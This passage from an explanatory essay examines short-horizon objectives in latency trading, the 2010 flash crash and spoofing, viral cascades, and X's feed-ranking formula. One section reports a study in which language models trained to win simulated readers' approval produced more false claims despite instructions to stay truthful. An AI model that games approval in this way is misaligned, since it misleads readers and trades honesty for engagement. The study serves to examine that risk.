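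More recent evidence shows the race moving into new markets. McKay Brothers (2025), a company that builds fast links for traders, announced a London–Singapore connection for currency and cryptocurrency trading with a round trip of less than 137 milliseconds. The cities are roughly 10,900 km apart, so even a perfectly straight fibre would need about 109 milliseconds. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the first and second steps of arbitrage trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. On the Binance exchange, the largest concentration of trading in one common type of arbitrage moved from delays of 70–80 milliseconds to delays under 10, barely enough time for one message to reach the exchange and return. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) describes traders on blockchains, which are shared public records of transactions, who submit duplicate orders to improve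 their chances and congest the system for everyone else.

Races are harder to identify in CME's market. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds separate transactions reaching the matching engine within a few microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation. But one transaction might also have prompted the next, or the exchange's equipment might have bunched them together. Distinguishing these explanations would require records that include failed attempts, like those Aquilina and colleagues had for London, and CME's public data feed omits such attempts.

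### Wide dependence, little control

The firm in Carteret depends on prices in Illinois and, through them, on news from almost anywhere, but it can influence very little of this. The futures price that triggered the trade moved before the firm decided anything, and even with a longer horizon the firm could barely affect later prices. An order for 1,000 SPY shares at $130 is worth $130,000, while the future often trades more than $200 billion in a day, over a million times as much. The firm has realistic control incentives only over its own buying and selling prices, like the invented trader, and over its place in the queue at Carteret.

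A millisecond trade affects more than the trading program has an incentive to control, particularly when many firms trade in the same way. These effects include higher trading costs for other investors. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) reports research finding that high-frequency trading also affects companies' financing costs and investment decisions, though not uniformly. If a company delays building a factory because capital has become more expensive, the delay doesn't change the profit on any millisecond trade, so trading programs have no incentive to cause or prevent it.

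### Years of planning for a few milliseconds

A firm that builds a program to make trades lasting milliseconds has to plan years ahead, even though the program doesn't. A microwave route takes perhaps six to twelve months to build after licensing begins, and its owner then has to recover the cost through years of small profits. CME sold its data centre in 2016 but agreed to rent space there for 15 years, and trading firms have competed for positions around the site.

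*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares this spending to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. To put invented numbers on it, let two firms compete for $10 million a year in arbitrage profits, and let a faster link cost $3 million a year. If both have the same speed they share the profits equally, and otherwise the faster firm takes everything. The first firm's yearly result, in millions of dollars, is:

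| | Rival keeps the old link | Rival buys the faster link |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the old link | 5 | 0 |
| Firm buys the faster link | 7 | 2 |

Each firm does better by buying the faster link, whatever its rival does, so both buy it and each makes $2 million instead of $5 million. Neither is then faster than the other, and a still faster link would start the contest again.

The firm's longer-term objective also gives it control incentives that its trading program lacks. A change in exchange rules next year would come too late to affect a five-millisecond trade, but it could make a $300 million cable nearly worthless. Aquilina and colleagues observe that companies profiting from the race have a significant incentive to preserve the status quo. Such a firm has good reason to lobby a regulator, even if every program it runs holds its purchases for less time than a signal takes to cross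 the country.

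## What happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. No news about companies or the economy explained either move. Many of the programs trading at the time had objectives that lasted only seconds or minutes. Almost none of them had an incentive to cause a crash, yet together they disrupted the whole American stock market.

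The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash jointly. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their joint findings to 30 September 2010. The timeline below, in Eastern time, follows the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### From 2:32 to 3:00

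Markets were under strain well before the crash. News about European government debt had unsettled investors since the morning, and at about 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 the Dow Jones, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5 per cent. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

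At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge that would make money if the shares the company owned lost value. The regulators did not name the company, but later studies identify it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Its order was about one and a half times as large as all the buy orders then waiting in the E-mini's book.

| Time | Event |
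|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program begins selling. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and long-term investors buy. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini and SPY each fall about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7 per cent. |
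| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 per cent of the morning's depth. The exchange, CME, pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices steady and then begin to rise. |
| about 2:45 | Buyers start to disappear from many individual shares and funds. |
| about 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling. |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

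CME's system automatically paused trading whenever the next trade would have moved the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause.

The trouble in individual shares began just as the E-mini was about to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, and the fall in the index set off these pauses at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Many firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely.

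Market makers had to keep both a bid and an ask in the order book. Those who didn't want to trade met this requirement with stub quotes, prices so extreme that nobody was expected to accept them, such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. Once the realistic bids were gone, an order to sell at any available price could execute at a stub quote. According to figures quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

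Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Many came from ordinary customers' orders, including stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. But of the about 2 billion shares that changed hands in those twenty minutes, over 98 per cent traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

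### The nine per cent rule

The fund's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Limiting sales to a small share of volume keeps a seller from overwhelming the market only if high volume means that many people want to buy. But intermediaries can raise the volume without keeping what they buy. If one contract passes through five intermediaries, it adds several trades to the count, though only the last buyer still holds it.

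To see the effect, suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute no matter what happens, and that intermediaries resell each contract from the program k times within the same minute. Let S_t be the program's sales in minute t and V_t the total volume. Then

S_t = 0.09 × V_{t−1}

V_t = 10,000 + (1 + k) × S_t.

If the volume was 10,000 in the minute before the program started, its sales are:

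| Resales per contract (k) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,953 | 3,185 | 4,626 | 6,313 |

Without resales, the program's sales settle at 989 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, they settle at about 1,957. With twelve, they keep growing, because each contract sold adds 13 to the volume, and the program sells 9 per cent of that, or 1.17 contracts, a minute later. Sales grow without limit when 0.09 × (1 + k) exceeds 1, where k is the number of resales per contract, so the threshold is just over ten resales. The number of investors who want to own the contracts is the same in all three cases.

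The regulators found that the real program did sell faster as volume rose, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The invented numbers can't show how much of the crash this caused, because they leave out the falling price, which eventually attracts buyers, and because the fastest reselling that day lasted only seconds.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 2.4 million E-mini contracts changed hands per day over the three days before 6 May, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace, a program selling at 9 per cent of volume would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program took about twenty minutes. Within the previous year, the same fund had made a sale at least as large, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had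 taken more than five hours to sell.

The fund presumably wanted a good price, so its objective depended partly on the E-mini's price. But the program's target did not include price, so it did not require the program to slow down as the price fell, even as its sales made the hedge more expensive for the fund.

### Sixteen accounts that traded as usual

High-frequency traders were obvious suspects, so Kirilenko and colleagues examined their trading using confidential records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour, classing an account as an intermediary if, on 3 to 5 May, it bought and sold regularly while keeping its holdings small relative to its trading. The 16 most active intermediaries formed the high-frequency group, which accounted for 34 per cent of all trading on those three days. Membership depended only on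 those days, so an account that accumulated contracts on 6 May would have stayed in the group.

The group's combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, including the day of the crash. To test whether its trading pattern had changed, Kirilenko and colleagues fitted this equation to each second of trading:

Δy_t = α + φ·Δy_{t−1} + δ·y_{t−1} + Σ β_i·Δp_{t−i} + ε_t.

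Here y is the group's holdings, Δy is the change in them during one second, and Δp is the change in price. The sum covers the current second and the twenty before it, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain. A negative δ means the group tends to sell when it holds a lot, and a positive β means it tends to buy when prices rise. The researchers then let all these coefficients take different values while prices were crashing. For the high-frequency group, only one of the differences was statistically significant, and a test of all of them together found no clear change, whereas the slower intermediaries' pattern did change.

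This is good evidence that the high-frequency group did not suddenly change how it traded. But the records cover only completed trades, so they would not show a trader cancelling its waiting buy orders. They also cover only futures, not the stock market, where the regulators found that some high-frequency firms kept trading while others cut back or stopped.

Intermediaries could still make the fall worse without changing their behaviour, because they rely on somebody else being ready to buy from them. On an ordinary day, an intermediary can buy from a hurried seller and soon pass the contracts on to a longer-term investor. Between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. That left about 30,000 contracts for other traders to hold, but all the intermediaries together, fast and slow, never held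 more than 6,000.

The fast traders followed the same rule throughout, but they helped at first and then did harm. They absorbed some of the fund's selling until they held about 3,300 contracts, near their usual limit. Then they reduced their holdings as they normally would, and for a few minutes they competed with the fund for the few buyers left.

The high-frequency traders also tended to trade just before price changes, which fits the practice of picking off stale quotes. On 3 to 5 May, they did about 34 per cent of all aggressive selling, meaning sales to buyers whose orders were already waiting. Their share rose to 55 per cent in the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell. They behaved similarly on 6 May. Normally about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price, with more orders behind them. When the whole order book held only about a thousand contracts, the same behaviour could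 push the price down several steps at once.

An earlier draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. It added that their holdings were too small for them to have caused or prevented the fall unless they had traded very differently. The published version is more careful about cause and effect, since prices and holdings influence each other.

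A longer horizon could have given these traders a reason to steady the market. The E-mini reached its low of 1,056 points at about 2:45 and was back at 1,123.75 by 3:06. At $50 a point, anyone who bought at the bottom and held for about twenty minutes gained nearly $3,400 per contract. A trader whose objective ends within seconds gets nothing from a recovery that takes twenty minutes. But holding would have been risky, because nobody at 2:45 could be sure prices would recover.

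### What set it off?

The regulators mainly blamed the fund's large sale, made without regard to price in a market that was already short of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and found that the data fit this explanation. They also built a simulation in which similar sales produce a crash without any bad news. In their model, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth.

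They also compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when CME handled a record volume of messages. Markets were under similar stress on both days, and the E-mini's price followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, but it did not suddenly crash in 2011. Heavy message traffic and anxious investors were therefore not enough by themselves to cause the crash.

But the sale wasn't enough by itself either. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and most of the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The market recovered anyway because longer-term buyers had arrived. Kirilenko and colleagues report in their draft that these buyers bought more than 110,000 contracts net in the 23 minutes after the pause, enough to match the longer-term sellers.

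Analysts also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers for others to accept, which puts less direct pressure on prices than selling immediately to waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, using the fund's own trading data, found that about half its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation for the depth of the fall. Normally, arbitrageurs who notice that the E-mini is cheap relative to SPY buy the future and sell SPY, so a large seller in Chicago can reach buyers in New York through them. Menkveld (2017) explains that if this link fails, the seller meets only local buyers, and a sale that the combined markets could absorb may overwhelm one of them. INSEAD Knowledge reports that arbitrage between the markets slowed before prices dropped,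 and that price differences between them widened. The fund sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown, when E-mini prices were recovering more slowly than SPY prices, so the sale was very costly.

CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton thought the links between markets had made the crash worse. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that arbitrageurs had spread the disruption to other trading venues within minutes. Trading firms told regulators that they were still buying the E-mini and selling shares or SPY when prices were near their lowest.

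These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Arbitrage carries selling pressure from futures to shares, and it also brings the share market's buyers to the futures market. It could have spread the early fall to shares. Then, once too few arbitrageurs were still trading, the fund's program could have run short of buyers. The abstract of Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* calls their evidence "suggestive", which seems right for an event that happened once.

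Another possible explanation is order-flow toxicity. Order flow is toxic when market makers often lose money to traders who know more than they do. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who found abnormally high toxicity in the hours before the crash. If market makers noticed it, they had good reason to offer to buy and sell less. This could explain why the market was fragile by 2:30, but several hours of high toxicity can't by itself explain why prices collapsed at 2:41 and not at noon.

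Price data was also arriving late. Aldrich and colleagues found growing delays in some reports of SPY trades from about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders might have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned once they knew which prices were old. The rush of trading might instead have caused the backlog. Aldrich and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the primary cause of the crash.

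### Sarao's spoofing

Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, did have a reason to move the market. He used spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel before anyone can trade with them, in order to mislead other traders about how much people want to buy or sell.

An invented example shows how it can pay. A spoofer sells 100 E-mini contracts at 1,120.00 points. The spoofer then posts very large sell orders slightly above the market price. Other traders see them, expect the price to fall and lower their bids. When the price reaches 1,119.50, the spoofer buys back the 100 contracts and cancels the large orders. The profit is

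0.50 × 50 × 100 = 2,500 dollars.

The spoofer's plan might last only minutes, but it works by changing the price of the whole S&P 500, so it creates a short-horizon incentive to control a whole market. The spoofer profits by moving the price, whereas the firm racing to Carteret reacts to a price that has already moved.

In its complaint against Sarao, the CFTC (2015) described a program that typically kept four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the book at successive price levels. According to Hedgeweek's report of the later court order, the program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total on 6 May, and its orders changed over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the book.

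Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, so they can't have been pushing prices down during the fall, although they might already have discouraged buyers. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether sell orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, tend to come before price falls. They found either no relationship or a minuscule one. They conclude that his spoofing is highly unlikely to have caused the crash, though they can't rule out that other traders' programs were reacting to such orders.

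FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* adds that Sarao was accused of spoofing thousands of times over several years, and that this makes his conduct on 6 May look habitual. This shows that spoofing alone was not enough to cause a crash, but it may still have made a difference on a day when buyers were already scarce.

The official claim became more limited over time. Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC (2016). He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to a later CFTC release, the court order found that his actions "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance", a much weaker claim than saying he caused the crash. He had originally faced 22 charges with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for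 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge in Chicago gave him a year of home detention in January 2020, partly because he had helped the government identify other market cheats. He had already spent four months in a London jail.

Even if Sarao's orders contributed to the crash, he probably did not plan it. A spoofer needs only a small, brief fall in the price. Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen that his orders would lead to a crash. He had a control incentive over the price of the E-mini, but the collapse of Accenture's shares would have been a side effect.

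### How far it spread and what lasted

Influences on the crash came from overseas, but many of its effects did not reach that far. Worries about Greek debt had weakened the market, and Sarao's orders came from London. But at 2:45 p.m. in New York it was 7:45 p.m. in London and 3:45 a.m. in Tokyo, so the main stock exchanges in both cities were closed.

Canada's stock markets were open during the crash. A review by the country's market regulator, IIROC (2010), found that Canadian prices began to fall two minutes after American prices and also recovered two minutes later. Light needs only about two milliseconds to travel from New York to Toronto, so distance can't explain the delay. Traders and their systems took time to respond. After the American fall, several electronic traders quickly withdrew from a market in which buyers were already scarce. Stop-loss orders then deepened the falls in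 many of the less frequently traded shares.

IIROC closely examined 47 securities with especially unusual price movements. It found no mistaken orders or computer faults that had started the decline, and no single factor common to all 47. The day after the crash, IIROC announced that it had cancelled two trades in the energy company Fortis and changed the prices of 152 others, raising every price below $21.60 to that level.

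Aldrich and colleagues say the E-mini was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55, while Kirilenko and colleagues put the recovery at 3:06. They probably measure from different starting points, since the sharp fall began at about 2:42 but the price had been slipping since 2:32. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent below the previous close, with the Dow down 348 points. Some of that loss came before the crash.

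Some investors' losses were permanent, because the exchanges and FINRA, a body that oversees American brokers, cancelled only trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from the 2:40 price. Suppose two people each owned a share worth $40 at 2:40, and their stop-loss orders sold at $15 and $17. The first sale was 62.5 per cent below the 2:40 price, so it was cancelled and the seller got the share back. The second was 57.5 per cent below, so it stood, and the seller lost $23 on a share that might be worth nearly $40 again ten minutes later. The crash led regulators to introduce new trading halts for individual shares.

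### Later flash events

Sudden falls followed by quick recoveries are fairly common. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) used order records for 37 large French shares and found 148 flash crashes in Paris in 2013, an average of four per share. Most were probably too small for the public to notice, and none triggered the exchange's safeguards. In one of them, the engineering company Technip fell 2.35 per cent in fifteen minutes and then partly recovered. Unlike Kirilenko and colleagues, Bellia and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders both started and worsened the crashes, while slower traders bought at the lower prices. The two groups reached different conclusions partly because they defined high-frequency traders differently. The Paris data include investment banks with high-frequency operations, which made 61 per cent of all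 trades and did not always keep their holdings small, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues selected only accounts that kept their holdings small. Larger markets have had similar shocks. American government bond prices shot up on 15 October 2014, and the pound fell on 7 October 2016. Commenting on the pound's fall, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described a series of flash events spreading to fast electronic markets whose size had once helped to protect them.

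## What does an attempt to go viral within hours depend on?

Suppose a campaigner posts a video at noon and wants as many people as possible to share it by noon the next day. Later shares don't count, so the horizon is one day. The result depends on strangers in dozens of countries, each deciding whether to pass the video on. Posts on social media can spread in a cascade, where each share prompts more shares, much as falling prices during the flash crash triggered automatic sales that pushed prices down further.

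### Just below and just above one

Let r be the average number of new shares that each share produces. If 100 people share the video at the start, the first round adds 100r shares, the second adds 100r², and after n rounds the total is

100 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ).

| New shares per share (r) | After 8 rounds | After 24 rounds | After 48 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 613 | 928 | 994 |
| 1.0 | 900 | 2,500 | 4,900 |
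| 1.1 | 1,358 | 9,835 | 105,719 |

At 0.9, the total never passes 1,000. At 1.1, it keeps growing until the video runs out of new people to reach. After 8 rounds, the total at 1.1 is only about twice the total at 0.9, but after 48 rounds it is more than a hundred times as large. Whether a day is a long horizon therefore depends on how quickly people reshare. A day holds 48 rounds if they usually take half an hour, but only 8 if they take three hours.

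For most real posts, r, the average number of new shares each share leads to, is far below one. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter, each starting with a link to a news story, video, picture or petition. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, including the original. If every share had the same prospects, r would be about 0.23, since 1/(1 − 0.23) is 1.3. At that rate a cascade of 100 posts should almost never happen, yet about one in 4,000 grew at least that large.

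Part of the explanation is that a few accounts have millions of followers while most have very few. In a standard model of contagion on a random network, the tipping point for r is

c = 1 / (1 + (σ/k)²),

where k is the average number of contacts and σ is the standard deviation. If everyone has roughly the same number of contacts, c is close to 1. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 300, c is 0.1, and a post with an r of 0.23 is already above it. Most such posts still die out quickly, but a typical user is only a few steps from some enormous account, which can revive a fading cascade. The campaigner's result may turn on whether one particular stranger sees the video before the day is over.

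### One large broadcast or many small steps

Goel and colleagues also measured how cascades grow, using structural virality, which is the average number of steps between all pairs of posts in a cascade. Structural virality is just under 2 if 1,000 people reshare a video directly from one account, and 334 if they pass it along in a single line.

In the study, cascades of 100 to 1,000 posts ranged from nearly pure broadcasts to branching trees that scored above 30. The median score for pictures and videos stayed below 3, even in cascades of more than 10,000 posts. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, perhaps because few very large accounts promote them. A cascade's size was a poor predictor of its shape. Speed didn't predict shape either, as some cascades finished in under an hour and others took three days. Popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast.

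A post can "go viral" without spreading much from person to person. In July 2026, an Instagram video by Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, drew more than 300 million views in 24 hours, according to *Modi breaks Instagram Reel record as student protests sweep India* (Stan, 2026). A view count doesn't show how people found the video, but Modi already had a very large following. A campaigner with 200 followers needs someone with a large audience to share the post.

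The platform itself can spread a post, because platforms now recommend posts to people who don't follow the sender. A change in a platform's rules can therefore suddenly change how far a post spreads. Kumar (2026) reports in *No Reach For Unlabelled AI Content In Instagram* that Instagram tightened its policy in December 2026 so that realistic AI-generated photos, videos and audio without a label may not appear in recommendations.

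### What a headline test measures

A sender can't build a large following by tomorrow but can still change the post. Suppose a publisher shows headline A to 2,000 randomly chosen visitors and headline B to another 2,000. A gets 100 clicks and B gets 130. If the headlines were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in 25, so the publisher switches everyone to B.

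This is decent evidence about what makes this morning's visitors click, but it doesn't measure sharing. If 4 per cent of A's readers share the article and 2 per cent of B's do, A produces 2 shares per 1,000 visitors and B produces 1.3, so the publisher has chosen the worse headline for starting a cascade. Testing shares directly would take much longer, because 2,000 visitors to headline A would produce only about four shares.

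Senders also choose when to post, which affects who is awake for the first few rounds of sharing. Noon in London is early morning in New York and evening in Tokyo. Senders can also post many variants and promote whichever does best early on. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, discuss forecasts that rely on early results, known as "peeking". These forecasts work well because popular posts tend to become more popular, but a sender can't use them to decide what to write before posting.

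Posting many variants can partly make up for that. If each variant had an independent one in 4,000 chance of reaching 100 posts, about 2,800 variants would give an even chance that at least one succeeded. An automated account could write that many in a day, though a campaigner couldn't. The true number is probably higher, because real variants would compete for the same readers.

### The same songs in eight worlds

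A headline test measures how people respond to a post, but not how an audience behaves once its members see each other's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same market several times. Visitors to their website, Music Lab, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The two experiments attracted 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with teenagers.

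In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Assignment was random, and every song started with zero downloads.

A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Popular songs were also more dominant in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The independent group's favourite songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and its least favourite songs rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

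Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which sorted the songs by downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Sorting made popularity more obvious and also put popular songs where people look first. The visitors differed too, as 36 per cent were women in the first experiment and 74 per cent in the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Music Lab had no resharing, so it is evidence about people following a crowd rather than about cascades of posts. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where people talk to each other and companies advertise.

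If apparent popularity attracts people, a sender has a reason to fake it. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a later music-market experiment in which the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity before 12,207 participants chose what to hear and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A campaigner who buys likes in the first hour is trying for a similar effect. The purchased likes mislead other people about demand, as Navinder Sarao's sell orders did.

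### How much of a cascade can anyone predict?

Martin and colleagues tried to predict the size of Twitter cascades using only information available before each post went out. They used 852 million posts from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. They measured how much of the variation in cascade size the predictions explained. A score of zero per cent is no better than always guessing the average, and 100 per cent is perfect.

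| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Topic, website, posting time and other facts about the post | almost none |
| The same, plus how well the link had done before | under 5% |
| Basic facts about the sender, such as number of followers | nearly 20% |
| Everything, including the sender's past success | 42% |

The last figure rose to 48 per cent for posts with complete information. The average number of reposts the sender had previously received did almost as well on its own as everything else combined. A sender can raise that average over months or years, but hardly at all within a day.

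These are 2015 methods, and a current AI model could probably judge a video's appeal much better than a topic label can. But Martin and colleagues also simulated a network of 7 million users in which the forecaster knew who the sender was and exactly how appealing the post was. When all posts were equally appealing, the forecaster could explain 93 per cent of the variation. When appeal varied by only 15 per cent, the figure fell to 60 per cent, probably because more appealing posts sometimes produce very large and erratic cascades. Better judgement of the post can't raise that figure, because the forecaster already knew everything except how each person would happen to react. The exact number is less certain, since the simulation left out features of real networks such as tight groups of friends.

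The campaigner therefore depends on distant people in a different way from the trader in New York. News from Chicago reaches the trader before the decision to buy, while the strangers make their decisions after the campaigner has posted. Those decisions lie on the causal path from the post to the number of shares, so the campaigner can have a control incentive over people all over the world, even with a one-day horizon. But the campaigner can't foresee most of these decisions, and has little influence over them beyond the post itself and perhaps some fake likes.

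### Training a model to please an audience

Language models can learn from an audience's choices much faster than a publisher can run headline tests. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two posts about each article, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers, each with a different life story, who chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write posts like the winner. In the version below, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

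| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trained model beat the original | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with false claims, before training | 1.66% | 7.78% |
| Posts with false claims, after training | 4.79% | 5.53% |

After training, Qwen's rate of false claims almost tripled, even though it was instructed to stay truthful. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The training rewarded whatever readers preferred at that moment, so it would not have penalized the model for causing a false belief that lasted for years.

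But Llama's false claims became less common, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. The result also depends on who the readers are. With a second simulated audience, defined by traits such as age and income, Qwen's rate of false claims rose less steeply, from 2.70 to 4.79 per cent, and a simpler training method reduced the rate in both models. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. The experiment also measured approval but not cascades, because the simulated readers never reshared anything.

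### AI-made posts on real platforms

Field evidence suggests that AI gives senders a modest advantage. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments, which would amount to about 16 per cent across the whole scale. By comparison, the most popular 1 per cent of posts received at least 70 times as many reactions and comments as a typical post.

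Most of the advantage was associated with features that people can copy without AI. Greater length accounted for 60 per cent of it and fewer links for 34 per cent. The study can't establish cause and effect, because authors may use AI more on posts they care about.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied posts on X, formerly Twitter, that volunteers had flagged as misleading in the platform's fact-checking system. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1 per cent of flagged image posts as among all of them, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among the most popular flagged videos. Their engagement came more from likes, and less from replies and reposts, than that of real images in a misleading context, which doesn't look much like spread through many steps. But popular posts are probably more likely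 to attract a volunteer's attention, and AI images that fooled everyone would be missing from the data.

Volunteers typically wrote the first note on an AI-generated image or video more than 11 hours after it was posted, about two hours later than for real images and videos presented in a misleading context. Readers see a note only after enough other volunteers have rated it helpful, which takes longer still. A sender who cares only about the first few hours therefore has little reason to fear a correction.

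## What does ranking posts for the next click do to a worldwide public?

The campaigner's video competes with thousands of other posts for a place on each person's screen, and on most large platforms a recommender system chooses among them. It predicts how the person will react to each post and puts the posts with the best predictions at the top. Companies tune their feeds for engagement, session length and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each ranking decision, the platform looks only a few seconds or minutes ahead, but it uses the recorded behaviour of everyone else it serves.

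### From a few thousand posts to 35

X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. X (2026) describes the overall design, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 version, adds many of the numbers. When someone opens the app, this happens:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. Others come from a search of posts across the whole platform, which represents the person and each post as lists of numbers and looks for close matches.
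2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.
3. A neural network reads the person's history of likes, replies and shares, then estimates the probability of each possible reaction to each post. The August version makes about sixty predictions per post.
4. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
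5. Adjustments follow. A post from a stranger keeps 75 per cent of its score, for example, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent.
6. The system selects the 50 best posts, removes any that break visibility rules, and shows 35.
7. It logs what the person does next. The log becomes part of the person's history, and engineers can use many people's logs to retrain the network.

Step 4 uses the formula

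score = Σ weight_i × P(reaction_i).

Twitter published an earlier version of its engagement formula in 2023, the first such release by a major platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. X released the current system's weights on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

Suppose Ana, in Lisbon, follows a photographer who has just posted a picture of a harbour, and a stranger abroad has posted an angry claim about a politician. The weights below are X's, as transcribed in *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026). The example uses invented probabilities and leaves out most of the sixty reactions.

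| Reaction | Weight | Chance (photo) | Points (photo) | Chance (angry post) | Points (angry post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
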